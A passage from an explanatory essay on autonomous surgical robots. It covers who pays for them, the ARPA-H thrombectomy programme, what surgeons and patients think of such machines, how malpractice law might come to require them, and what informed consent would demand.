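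Insurers could either increase or reduce the pressure on surgeons to hand over control. So far, American insurers have paid for the growing use of teleoperated robots. *Trends in Use of Robotic Surgery for Privately Insured Patients* reports that the robotic share of four operations rose between 2010 and 2018 from 0.5% to 11.9% under Medicare and from 0.3% to 9.2% under private insurance. *The Association of Robot-assisted Versus Pure Laparoscopic Radical Nephrectomy with Perioperative Outcomes* (2020) suggests that its findings on robotic kidney removal may lead insurers to examine the practice more closely. Sheetz and colleagues propose that Medicare pay for robotic surgery only if hospitals record the results, as it has done for other unproven techniques.

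An insurer would have reason to prefer an autonomous machine if it saved more on complications than it added in fees. If a serious complication costs the insurer $50,000, cutting the rate from 3% to 1% saves an average of $1,000 per operation. If the machine added $2,700, as the teleoperated robot did to hospitals' costs for kidney removal, the insurer would lose an average of $1,700 per operation despite the lower complication rate.

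Professional guidelines lagged behind the use of surgical robots in at least one country. *Trends in robotic upper gastrointestinal and hepatopancreatobiliary surgery in Australia* found that robotic operations increased between 2013 and 2023, but still calls for national registries, training programmes and practice guidelines. A guideline recommending an autonomous machine would put much more pressure on a surgeon than an advertisement would, because a surgeon who didn't follow it might have to explain why.

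### Patients who have no surgeon

The case for machines is different where patients cannot get an operation at all. Haworth and colleagues cite estimates that 67% of the world's population lacks access to surgical care, and that the United States will lack 10,100 to 19,900 surgical specialists by 2036.

The US government is funding autonomous surgery largely for this reason. In August 2026 ARPA-H, a federal agency that pays for high-risk health research, announced awards of up to $175.3 million over five years under its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR) programme. The programme mainly targets strokes caused by a clot in a large artery of the brain. A specialist can remove the clot by passing instruments up through the blood vessels, an operation called thrombectomy. According to ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics*, 335,000 Americans a year are eligible for the operation,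 but only 12% receive it. The agency attributes this to a shortage of trained surgeons and to distance, as more than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can do the operation. It estimates that every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability and about $10,000 in healthcare costs.

Four teams are building robots to perform the operation. Siemens Healthineers and Philips are adapting existing imaging and catheter technology. Magnendo plans to steer a wire through the vessels with a magnet that a robot moves outside the body. The University of California San Diego is developing a soft robot that grows along the vessel. A fifth team, Kitware, will build a simulator for testing all four. Stanford and Berkeley are working on devices small enough to travel inside the body.

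After 24 months, the teams must demonstrate autonomous capabilities on a laboratory bench or in a biological model. After 60 months, in about 2031, they must demonstrate fully autonomous operations in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. The programme could therefore meet every target without treating a living patient.

Where no surgeon is available, the machine should be compared with no operation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that out of 100 stroke patients, 50 regain their independence if a surgeon removes the clot, 40 if a machine does and 30 if nobody does. Using the machine would mean that ten fewer patients regain their independence in a hospital with a surgeon, but ten more in a hospital without one. A machine that performs worse than surgeons could therefore still be the right choice for most of the 295,000.

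Some of those patients could reach a surgeon late. If ARPA-H's figure holds over an hour, an hour's journey adds 234 days of disability. For these patients, the machine should be compared with a delayed operation by a specialist, or with a robot that a specialist controls from a distance.

The access argument also depends on a machine that can operate without a surgeon present. A small hospital with nobody who can perform a thrombectomy also has nobody who can take over from the machine. ARPA-H therefore wants robots that complete whole operations "without direct human input", which is level 5 autonomy or close to it. A machine that needs a surgeon's supervision could help surgeons in large hospitals, but it would do little for the patients the agency is spending the money to help.

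If such machines succeed in small hospitals, managers of large hospitals will see their results. A record of thousands of successful thrombectomies would be impressive, but it would show only that the machine is better than no treatment. A surgeon under pressure to hand over control would have to point out that nobody had compared the machine with a surgeon.

### What developers want the surgeon to do

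Developers generally describe a surgeon who stays in charge but stops operating. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs that autonomy in surgery will grow as it has in cars, where cruise control and lane keeping came first. The robot would take over tasks such as suturing, clipping and cutting, and announce each one in advance, while the surgeon supervised and made higher-level decisions. He argued this would also relieve the shortage of surgeons.

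That follows only if supervising takes less of a surgeon's time than operating. The kidney robot took about three times as long as the surgeon and needed a person to approve every cutting plan. A surgeon who supervised several machines at once would save time, but could not take over from two of them simultaneously.

In *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, Krader interviews Uday Devgan, the eye surgeon who performed the first robotic cataract operations on humans in October 2025. He used Polaris, a robot made by Horizon Surgical Systems. Devgan controlled it throughout five of the ten operations. In the other five, he only supervised for part of the time. He reports excellent vision and no complications, but ten patients are weak evidence. By the method applied earlier to the small experiments, the true complication rate could be as high as 31%. For the five operations in which he only supervised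 for part of the time, it could be as high as 52%.

Devgan is "100% certain" that within his career an autonomous robot will outperform the top 1% of cataract surgeons. He still expects surgeons to supervise every operation, whether from a few feet or "a few thousand miles away". A remote supervisor could stop the robot, but if it broke down, someone in the room would have to finish the operation.

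Krieger presents the robot as a solution to the shortage of surgeons, whereas Devgan says its benefit will be to make every surgeon's results as good as those of the best. If he is right, nearly every cataract surgeon will face pressure to hand over control, because patients would do better with the machine than with 99 out of 100 surgeons.

### Reasons surgeons and hospitals hold back

Surgeons are enthusiastic about AI but less interested in having it operate for them. Arboit, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons’ Awareness, Expectations, and Involvement with Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 496 doctors and medical students in 2021 and 148 in 2024. Averaged over the two surveys, 96.6% were willing to use AI in their practice. On a scale from 1 to 6, interest in automating surgery fell from 3.75 to 3.35, while interest in AI for administrative work rose from 3.98 to 4.61. When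 respondents described the risks in their own words in 2024, they most often mentioned reduced human involvement.

The fall in interest may partly reflect who answered. Arboit and colleagues sent the first survey through the mailing list of IRCAD (an institute in Strasbourg) and WebSurg before an IRCAD webinar on AI and surgery, and ran the second at the annual meeting of the European Association for Endoscopic Surgery. But other surveys had similar results. In *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level* (2025), 20 of 55 surgeons chose AI guidance, which would leave the surgeon operating, as the new robotic function they most wanted. The 24 surgeons in *Technology-assisted visceral surgery* mostly expected AI to become significant in abdominal surgery within five years, but thought autonomous robots were unlikely to.

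Taghipour, Mostafavinia and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 Iranian surgeons for *Surgeon Attitudes Toward AI-Enhanced Robotic Surgery*. The surgeons supported machines that assist them or share control but were sceptical of unsupervised ones. They were unsure who would be liable for a machine's error, and they worried about cost and about losing their own skills. İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026) asked seven clinicians and three engineers about a design for a gynaecological robot in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*. Many insisted that a physician supervise it. But the design already required a physician to approve every irreversible step, and no prototype existed, so the interviews cannot show how the participants would respond to a machine with a good record.

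Fear of liability could keep surgeons from using a machine even if they trust it. In *Ethical Problems When Using Artificial Intelligence Assistance During Surgery*, the legal scholar Sara Gerke suggests that surgeons may avoid AI tools for this reason, though her team was still investigating how common the fear is. She also notes that a surgeon has little time during an operation to decide whether a tool's advice is sound.

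*Humanization of Surgical Care in the Robotic Age* describes early research suggesting that even teleoperated robots shift surgeons' professional identity from manual skill towards managing technology. An autonomous machine would take away the manual work. Few surgeons seem to fear for their jobs, since about 14% of respondents in both of Arboit's surveys were concerned about displacement.

Patients may also refuse autonomous surgery, which could slow its adoption, although patient demand helped teleoperated robots spread. In *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, 1,221 members of the public viewed autonomous surgery less favourably than robots that assist a surgeon. All the patients interviewed for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* expected their surgeon to be physically present, which would rule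 out Devgan's distant supervisor.

Cost has done little to slow the adoption of surgical robots in the United States, where hospitals kept buying them even though they made operations more expensive. It may have slowed adoption more in England. In *Trends in the diffusion of robotic surgery*, Marcus, Hughes‐Hallett and colleagues (2017) found that between 2006 and 2014 robots spread quickly through National Health Service prostate surgery, less quickly through partial kidney removal and slowly through hysterectomy. They think the high cost to hospitals might explain the earliest delays.

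Teleoperated robots did not raise the fear of liability in this form, because a surgeon always directed the instruments. That fear now gives surgeons a reason to operate by hand, which is accepted practice. It would give them a reason to use the machine if courts began to ask injured patients' surgeons why they had not used it.

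## When the law would expect a surgeon to use the better machine

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, says that doctors are not yet negligent for working without AI, because using it is not yet customary. Medical Economics (2025) reports that Sara Gerke's team held focus groups on liability with 18 American and European surgeons. The surgeons did not see AI as part of the current standard of care, but many expected it to become so. The review also reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims naming the use of AI as a possible factor. A surgeon sued for declining to hand over control would face the opposite claim, that a machine should have done the operation.

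### How a new technique becomes the standard of care

American malpractice cases usually depend on expert witnesses, because a jury cannot tell on its own what a competent surgeon would have done. For most of the twentieth century, the experts testified mainly about custom, meaning what doctors ordinarily did. Doctors were usually safe if they followed custom but took a legal risk if they tried something new, even if the new method was better on average.

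Other trades had less protection. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, trace the change to *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about a tugboat that sailed the Atlantic in 1928 without a working radio and so could not receive storm warnings. Although tugboat owners had no general custom of carrying radios, Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that the lack of one was negligent, since a suitable radio was cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

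In a later case, Hand expressed negligence as a formula: leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L), or B < PL. In the invented operation used earlier, the machine cuts the serious-complication rate from 3% to 1%, so P is 0.02. If the machine costs $250,000 a year and the hospital uses it 100 times, B is $2,500 per operation. Under the formula, the hospital should then use the machine if a serious complication does more than $125,000 of harm (2,500 ÷ 0.02). The $50,000 that a complication might cost an insurer would not be enough, but a court would also count the patient's pain, disability and lost earnings.

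American courts long excused medicine from this kind of reasoning, but they do so less and less. By 2000, a dozen states had expressly stopped deferring to medical custom, according to a count that Froomkin and colleagues cite. By 2009, almost half the states judged doctors by what care was reasonable instead of what most doctors did. Courts also used to compare doctors with others in their area, under the locality rule, but now they mostly compare specialists with others in their specialty nationwide.

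In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held that eye doctors should have routinely tested patients under 40 for glaucoma, even though the specialty's custom was not to. The court reasoned that the test was cheap and the disease did serious damage. Critics attacked the decision, and no other court followed it directly. The case would be a weak precedent for requiring an autonomous surgical machine, which costs far more than a glaucoma test.

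New techniques have more often become standard because doctors adopted them. In 1910, a Washington court declined to treat failing to take an X-ray as negligence in itself, after hearing that doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928, an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be evidence of negligence, and by 1961 the duty to X-ray injuries was well established. Automated defibrillators took about ten years to go from the first reports of clinical use, in the late 1970s, to endorsement for first responders by a working group of the American Heart Association in 1988.

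Courts can also make a technique the standard too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic monitoring of the baby's heart would halve deaths during labour. Later studies undermined that prediction, but malpractice verdicts against doctors continued. If courts had made the teleoperated robot the standard for gallbladder removal while hospitals were rushing to buy it, they would have pushed surgeons towards the method with more bile duct injuries.

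A guideline recommending an autonomous machine would strengthen an injured patient's case but would not decide it. Most American courts have been unwilling to treat guidelines as definitive proof of the standard of care and look at the individual case instead (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021).

### The English test

English law still protects accepted medical practice, within limits. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctors used neither relaxant drugs nor physical restraint. The doctors were not negligent, since a responsible body of medical opinion accepted their method, even though other doctors used different ones. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, and that the experts behind it must have weighed the risks and benefits.

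*Bolam* would protect a surgeon who operates by hand as long as a responsible body of surgeons supports doing so. If those surgeons' complication rate is three times the machine's, *Bolitho* would allow a judge to ask why they still support it. Long-standing practice would be a poor reason, but they could give a good one if the machine does worse in patients with scar tissue and this patient had some.

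In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) cites *Marriott* (1999), which could matter to surgeons without a machine. The court was prepared to find a doctor's failure to refer a patient for available tests logically indefensible, although the risk of serious harm was small. Berz also discusses the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments are effective and worth their cost. Following NICE guidance gives a doctor strong evidence of reasonable practice, and a doctor who departs from it has to explain why.

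### The prediction that courts will require the machine

Froomkin and colleagues wrote about diagnosis, especially the reading of scans. They assume that a machine will one day do significantly better than doctors on either missed disease or false alarms, and no worse on the other. They predict that malpractice law will then require hospitals to use it. Cost would rarely be an excuse, because software can analyse a scan from anywhere and, once trained, costs little per patient. Even expensive equipment can become standard if enough patients share it, as MRI scanners did, though they cost about $3 million each to buy and install.

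At first, hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor. The two might do better together than either alone, since they make different mistakes. If so, using both would be the standard of care. To save money, hospitals would then give each doctor more and more of the machine's results to check, until checking became a formality. Once the machine did as well alone as with a doctor, the doctor would add cost without benefit. A doctor who overruled it would run "a terrible malpractice risk". Medical students would choose other specialties, and the number of experts would shrink.

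The machine would still need those experts. It learns from scans they have labelled, so a sharper scanner requires new labelled images, and few people would be left to label them. The problem gets worse if the machine also chooses the treatment. If it always prescribes a drug for a certain cancer, no new patients receive radiation, and nobody learns whether radiation would have worked better. Froomkin and colleagues fear that the machine could stop improving, or keep recommending an inferior treatment, without anyone noticing, though they do not claim that it must deteriorate.

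Froomkin and colleagues would define the standard of care as the machine plus meaningful review by a doctor, even if the doctor no longer improves the average result. They would leave courts to work out what "meaningful" means. They also considered reviving the locality rule, or excusing doctors who do not use AI. Neither would remove hospitals' financial reasons for replacing doctors, and both would deprive some patients of a better diagnosis. Another option was to excuse doctors who overrule the machine unless they are grossly negligent, but this could encourage them to overrule it too often. Froomkin and colleagues admit that their own remedy is expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor, and some patients might not be able to afford the resulting care.

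### Which parts of the argument apply to surgery

Froomkin and colleagues expect courts to reason about treatment much as they would about diagnosis. But their reasons for expecting rapid change mostly do not apply to surgery. A surgical machine has to be in the room with the patient, the staff need training to use it, and it can injure people directly. Froomkin and colleagues say that such obstacles usually slow the adoption of medical technology, and that diagnostic software avoids them. They also consider robot surgeons a much more complex problem than diagnosis.

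Surgeons would probably not disappear as quickly as radiologists. The argument about radiologists assumes that another doctor is still treating the patient without them. In an operation, that doctor is the surgeon. Until a machine can handle every complication itself, a hospital that removed the surgeon would lose the person who has to take over. The hospital would still have a financial reason to make one surgeon supervise several machines, just as it would to give radiologists more scans to check.

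The loss of training data would affect some surgical machines more than others. Froomkin and colleagues note that machines can retrain themselves more easily on physical tasks such as grasping, because success is easy to measure. Surgical failures also tend to show sooner than diagnostic ones. A join in the bowel may leak within a week, while a missed tumour can stay hidden for years. But a machine cannot learn by trial and error on patients, and several prototypes learned by copying surgeons. If surgeons stopped operating, engineers would have nobody to record when teaching a machine a new operation. Teams that train their software in simulation would depend less on surgeons but would still need a way to check that the simulation resembles a patient.

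The remedy is harder to apply to surgery than the warning. A radiologist who reviews a scan makes a diagnosis, which can become new training data, but a surgeon who watches a machine does not operate. Requiring meaningful supervision would therefore keep a surgeon in the room without preserving surgical skill or producing new demonstrations. To do either, surgeons would have to keep doing some operations themselves, and in the invented example, every 100 such operations would mean two more patients with serious complications.

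### Berz's conditions for relying on a machine

Berz argues that better average results alone do not create a duty. Her article covers diagnostic software under English law and excludes robots that need a surgeon's supervision, so applying her argument to surgery is an inference.

She argues that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. It may also do worse for patients who were rare in its training data, so that the majority benefits at their expense. Regulatory approval does not settle these questions, because it deals mainly with safety and technical compliance.

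Doctors therefore need two kinds of information. Before adopting a system, they need to know what it is for, where its training data came from and where it performs badly. Berz calls this "pre-deployment transparency". To judge a particular result, they need to know things such as which features of the patient led to it, how certain the system is, and whether the patient differs from those in its training data. She calls this "post-deployment interpretability". The table gives her conditions for relying on a system and a possible surgical version of each.

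| The doctor | Berz's conditions for diagnostic AI | Possible surgical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| May use the system | Regulators have approved it, the patient has given informed consent, and the doctor judges it suitable | The machine has approval for this operation, and the patient agrees to it |
| Must use it or explain why not | A body such as NICE has also endorsed it, and doctors have adequate information about it | NICE recommends the machine, and the manufacturer discloses how it performed in different kinds of patient |
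| Must follow its result or explain why not | The doctor can also understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced that result | The surgeon can see the machine's plan and the reasons for it |
| Must not simply rely on it | The system lacks approval, the patient falls outside its intended use, or its result conflicts with other evidence | The patient has scar tissue, and the manufacturer has approval only for patients without it |

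Berz accepts a doctor's decision not to use an endorsed system if the system is unavailable, the patient refuses it or falls outside the cases it was designed for, or the doctor has evidence that it is biased. Berz does not accept unease or anecdotes about past failures as reasons.

The demand for an understandable reason makes more sense for a surgical plan than for the movements that carry it out. The kidney robot proposed each cut in advance, and its supervisor could reject it. An explanation of every small movement during the cut would come too late to be useful.

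A large, fair trial would also answer part of Berz's objection. She points out that doctors can rely on a drug without knowing the details of its trial, because the drug had to meet clear standards of safety and efficacy. A surgical machine that met equally strict standards would deserve similar trust, even if nobody could explain each of its movements. But Berz's concern about unusual patients would remain, since even a large trial can miss such patients.

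If surgeons performed the hypothetical operation 10,000 times a year, each year spent waiting for endorsement after a conclusive trial would mean 200 avoidable serious complications. A judge might not wait for NICE, because the court considers under *Bolitho* whether a practice is logical, and a practice can be illogical before any official body has condemned it.

### When following or rejecting the machine brings liability

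*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) starts from existing American law and covers eight situations in which a doctor receives advice from AI. According to *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, a summary by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, doctors in all eight situations are liable only if they depart from the standard of care and the patient is injured as a result. The table applies that rule and assumes, for simplicity, that the wrong treatment always causes an injury.

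| The AI recommends | The advice is | The doctor | Patient injured? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows it | No | No |
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Yes | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Rejects it | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Follows it | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Rejects it | Yes | No |
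| Non-standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Yes | Yes |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Rejects it | No | No |

A doctor who rejects good advice from an AI escapes liability if the advice was unusual, even though the patient is worse off. Price and colleagues conclude that the legally safest way for doctors to use AI is to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes the AI's ability to improve care. Surgeons could use a machine's surgical plan to confirm their own, but they couldn't use an autonomous machine's surgery that way, because the surgeon and the machine can't both make the same cut.

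Suppose a surgeon is advised to let an autonomous machine perform the operation. While operating by hand is standard care, a surgeon who declines is safe from liability, and one who hands over control is liable if the machine causes an injury. If handing over control becomes standard care, liability shifts to the surgeon who operates by hand and causes an injury, even though neither the surgeon's performance nor the machine's has changed.

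The change would probably be gradual. HealthExec quotes Price and colleagues' prediction that relying on AI will become a defence "well before" doctors are liable for rejecting it. For some time, surgeons might then be able to choose either method with little legal risk. In England, *Bolam* would have this effect if one responsible body of surgeons supported the machine and another still preferred to operate by hand. American jurors may favour the machine sooner, since *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment with 2,000 adults, found that people were less inclined to hold a doctor liable if the doctor had accepted AI advice.

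Froomkin and colleagues expect malpractice law to push doctors towards AI once a machine has proved superior. Price and colleagues think the law currently holds doctors back, but they are describing it before the standard of care has changed, so both can be right.

### What happens to a surgeon who declines

Suppose a large, fair trial has confirmed the 3% and 1% rates in the invented operation. A surgeon then operates by hand, and the patient suffers a serious complication.

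Froomkin and colleagues' argument is strongest when the hospital has already bought the better machine. A surgeon who refused to use it without a good reason would then probably fall below the standard of care. American doctors can sometimes defend themselves by showing that a respectable minority of the profession uses their method, but Froomkin and colleagues say this defence works only while experts genuinely disagree about which method is better. It would not help surgeons who simply refuse to modernise.

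Berz would first ask whether a body such as NICE had endorsed the machine and whether the surgeon had adequate information about it. Unless both were true, the surgeon would have no duty to use it. If both were true, the surgeon would need an evidence-based reason not to use it. Scar tissue would be one, since in the invented figures the machine harms 9% of scarred patients and the surgeon harms 6%. On Price and colleagues' analysis, a surgeon who operates by hand is safe from liability only while that is still standard care, whatever the trial found.

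The patient must also prove that the surgeon's decision probably caused the injury. On average, the machine would have spared at least 20 of every 30 patients whom the surgeon injures, so an injured patient could argue that there was at least a 67% chance of avoiding the injury with the machine. A civil court requires more than 50%.

A patient injured by the machine could not use the averages in the same way, because the chance that the surgeon would have avoided that injury could be anything from 0% to 100%. If courts accepted such statistics, it would be easier to sue a surgeon for keeping control than for handing it over. But Berz notes that English judges are reluctant to accept statistics in place of proof of what happened to a particular patient.

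If the hospital doesn't own the machine, the case for a duty is weaker. A hospital that performs the operation only 20 times a year would pay $12,500 per operation for the $250,000 machine. By Hand's formula, the purchase would be worthwhile only if a serious complication did more than $625,000 of harm. At 500 operations a year, that threshold falls to $25,000. A duty to buy the machine would therefore probably reach large hospitals first. Small hospitals could face a dilemma, since Maliha and colleagues think hospitals might be liable either for adopting AI they lack the expertise to vet or for failing to adopt AI that improves care.

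The surgeon in such a hospital cannot hand over control, and Berz accepts unavailability as a reason for not using a system. But the surgeon may be able to refer the patient to a hospital that has the machine. On the trial's figures, every 50 referrals would prevent one serious complication. That is a strong argument for referral if the operation can wait and the other hospital is nearby. In an emergency, the delay could do more harm than the machine prevents. *Marriott* suggests that an English court might examine a failure to refer, although the patient in that case missed tests altogether, whereas this patient would still have a competent operation. Froomkin and colleagues' national standard would put some pressure on the surgeon to refer, but Price and colleagues' rule would not until referral became standard care. Even without a duty to refer, the surgeon may have to tell the patient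 that the machine exists.

A surgeon whose own rate is below 1% has the best reason to decline, if their patients are as difficult as those in the trial. On Berz's view, the machine's superiority over the average surgeon does not count against this surgeon. Froomkin and colleagues also leave some room for such a surgeon, saying only that ethics would counsel "most" doctors to rely on a superior machine.

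A surgeon whose rate of serious complications is below the machine's 1% may struggle to prove it. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 consecutive operations without a serious complication, or three years' work for someone who does 100 a year. A surgeon with a true rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of such a run. A civil court does not require 95% confidence, so a shorter record might persuade it, especially if the hospital had audited the results.

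If operating by hand were no longer standard care, even this surgeon would depart from the standard in every operation, and under Price and colleagues' rule could be liable for any resulting injury. The surgeon's main protection would be causation, because average rates of 0.5% against 1% give an injured patient no reason to think that the machine would probably have done better.

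## What to tell the patient, and what the patient may refuse

A surgeon who is legally free to hand over control still needs the patient's agreement first. Courts had not yet tested how much doctors must tell patients about AI in their care when Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) appeared, so the best guide is older law on risks, alternatives and substitute surgeons.

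### Two tests for disclosure

Cohen's *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that American states split about evenly between two tests for what doctors must tell patients. The physician-based test, which the Kansas Supreme Court set out in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances. The patient-based test requires them to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. It comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a case about a young man who had back surgery without being told that it could paralyse him.

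In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable patient would care about it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. This patient-based test replaced *Bolam* in deciding which risks doctors must disclose. Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not warn her, believing that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, against their own interests. The court held that the doctor should have explained both the risk and the alternative.

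The patient-based test fairly clearly requires surgeons to disclose that an autonomous machine will do the cutting, because most people would want to know, especially if its complication rate differs from the surgeon's. The physician-based test is harder to apply, because surgeons have barely begun to use these machines and have no custom yet for what to tell patients about them. If the first surgeons to use them don't mention them, silence could become the custom.

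### Whether the machine is an instrument or an operator

Cohen writes mainly about AI that advises a doctor. He concludes that a doctor who doesn't mention such advice would usually not breach the duty of informed consent. Doctors also draw on lectures, journals and past patients, and nobody expects them to list these. He thinks the case for disclosure is stronger if the system is opaque, plays an outsized part in the decision, serves to cut costs, or is used in surgery.

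The closest precedents concern patients who were operated on by someone other than the surgeon they expected. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man agreed to have a particular urologist remove his kidney stones, but two of the urologist's colleagues operated instead. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that patients have a right to know who will operate. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court required surgeons to get the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation, if this increases the risk of injury.

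A surgeon who hands over control without telling the patient could be sued for lack of informed consent or for battery. An informed-consent claim ordinarily requires the patient to have suffered harm from an undisclosed risk and to show that they, or a prudent person in their position, would have refused had they known. Battery is physical contact without permission and requires no injury. In *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), a Pennsylvania court allowed a battery claim where another surgeon had started a back operation before the surgeon the patient had chosen arrived. If courts treated the machine like a substitute surgeon, a patient could sue for battery over an undisclosed handover even if the operation went perfectly.

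Under the patient-based test, the surgeon should tell the patient about the machine if it changes the risk, even if it is only an instrument. A manufacturer could object that the machine is an instrument and that surgeons don't ask permission for each instrument they use. "Instrument" is a reasonable description of AquaBeam, which removes tissue inside contours the surgeon has drawn, but a less accurate one of a machine that chooses its own cuts.

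### What patients want to know

For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee interviewed 50 adults in 2025. They recruited people who had recently had surgery at the university's medical centre, 23 of whom knew that a robot had assisted. The interviews typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included 32 open questions and seven closed ones. The researchers then sorted the answers into four themes:

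- Patients wanted thorough informed consent, so that they could decide what happened to their bodies.
- They feared new risks, such as software faults, power cuts, hacking and poorly trained staff.
- They trusted their surgeon more than the machine and expected the surgeon to oversee it.
- They saw benefits, including steadier movements, less tired surgeons and better access to surgery in small hospitals.

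Overall, 56% of patients were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have surgery in which a robot performed some actions itself. This fell to 43% if the robot controlled the instruments (the paper's abstract gives 46%), and to 14% if it made decisions that could leave them disabled. A robot has to control instruments to perform surgical actions, so some patients may have agreed to the general idea without picturing what it involved.

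The study's patients all came from one centre, and the researchers recruited them by email, which favours people comfortable with technology. They contacted 572 people to get 50 interviews. They also described several benefits of the machines before asking questions, which may have made patients more willing. Even if the 50 had been a random sample, 56% would be compatible with a true figure from 41% to 70%.

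Cohen cites a much larger survey, though it dates from 2017. For the consultancy PwC, YouGov asked more than 11,000 people whether they would let a robot operate instead of a doctor if studies showed that the robot did it better. For major surgery, willingness ranged from 27% in the UK, where 58% were unwilling, to 69% in Nigeria. Some people would refuse a machine even if they accepted that it was better, so a surgeon cannot assume that a patient will agree to one because its complication rate is lower.

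### What the conversation should cover

The table lists six topics for the consent conversation. Each percentage is the share of the Vanderbilt patients who wanted to know about the item on the researchers' list closest to that topic.

| Topic | What the surgeon should explain | Patients who wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's part | Which steps the machine performs and which the surgeon performs | 98% |
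| The machine's record | Its results in similar patients, and how uncertain they are | 78% |
| The surgeon's role | Whether the surgeon stays in the room, and who finishes the operation if the machine fails | 74% |
| The surgeon's results | Complication rate by hand, and experience with the machine | 86% |
| Alternatives | The same operation by hand, at this hospital or another | 74% |
| Software | Whether it has changed since the trial | Not on the list |

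A surgeon should describe what the machine will do during the operation rather than give its autonomy level, because "level 3 autonomy" would mean nothing to most patients. *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* (Chappell and Teven, 2023) says that the surgeon must explain when the automated parts occur and what she will do during them. "I will watch and can stop it" is incomplete if the surgeon will be supervising from another building, or can stop the machine but not finish the operation by hand.

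Chappell and Teven also want surgeons to admit they cannot know exactly how the machine's software reaches its decisions. Cohen doubts that the law requires this. Doctors recommend aspirin without telling patients that they don't know how it works, and he thinks good evidence that a treatment works may matter more than an explanation. Cohen's comparison seems right for surgical movements, because a patient learns more from the machine's complication rate than from hearing that nobody can explain its neural network. But the surgeon should mention the lack of an explanation if it means nobody can predict which patients the machine will harm.

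Courts disagree about whether surgeons must disclose their own results. Donna Johnson became quadriplegic after an operation on a brain aneurysm. According to evidence described in the Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1994), the risk of a bad outcome was about 10% with a master surgeon, 15% on average and 20–30% with her surgeon. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996) that a reasonable patient would have wanted to know about the surgeon's inexperience. Cohen says most American courts have rejected such a duty, on the theory that only information about the procedure is material. Wisconsin may have since changed its position, because its legislature was considering an amendment when Sterken and Van Sicklen wrote *Reshaping the Boundaries of Informed Consent in Wisconsin* (2013).

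An autonomous machine would weaken the majority's reasoning. Courts already expect doctors to tell patients about alternative procedures, and if the patient can choose between the machine and a surgeon, the surgeon's complication rate becomes part of that information. A personal rate would be more relevant than an average rate but less certain. A surgeon with two serious complications in the last 100 operations has a measured rate of 2%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

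The Vanderbilt patients wanted to know how long the robot had been in service because they did not want to be among the first people it operated on. After a software update, a patient could be among the first people the new version operates on, even if the hospital has had the robot for years. If the manufacturer changes the software after the patient has agreed to the operation, the surgeon should ask for consent again unless someone has shown that the results from the earlier version still apply.

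Surgeons should also disclose any fees they receive from the manufacturer. In *Moore v. Regents*, the California Supreme Court required doctors to disclose personal interests, financial or research-related, that might affect their judgement.

All this could easily overwhelm a patient. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information or by routinely demanding a signature on a consent form. Cohen warns that most patients do not understand even well-designed explanations. Surgeons should therefore start with whatever could change a patient's decision, and give the rest to patients who ask for it.

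### The same conversation with strong and weak evidence

Suppose a trial of the invented operation included 10,000 patients, half of whom had the machine. Serious complications occurred in 150 of the surgeons' patients (3%) and 50 of the machine's (1%). The surgeon might say:

"Out of 100 patients like you, about 3 have a serious complication when a surgeon operates, and about 1 when the machine does. These figures come from a large trial, so they are probably close to the truth."

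The true rates would probably lie between 2.5% and 3.5% for surgeons and between 0.7% and 1.3% for the machine. The surgeon could also say, correctly, that the machine cuts the risk by two-thirds, but the patient could not tell from that how large the risk was to begin with. At least 96 patients in 100 would have the same result either way, since the surgeon's three complications and the machine's one can affect at most four people. Some patients would still think it foolish to accept any extra risk, while others might accept it to have a surgeon they know.

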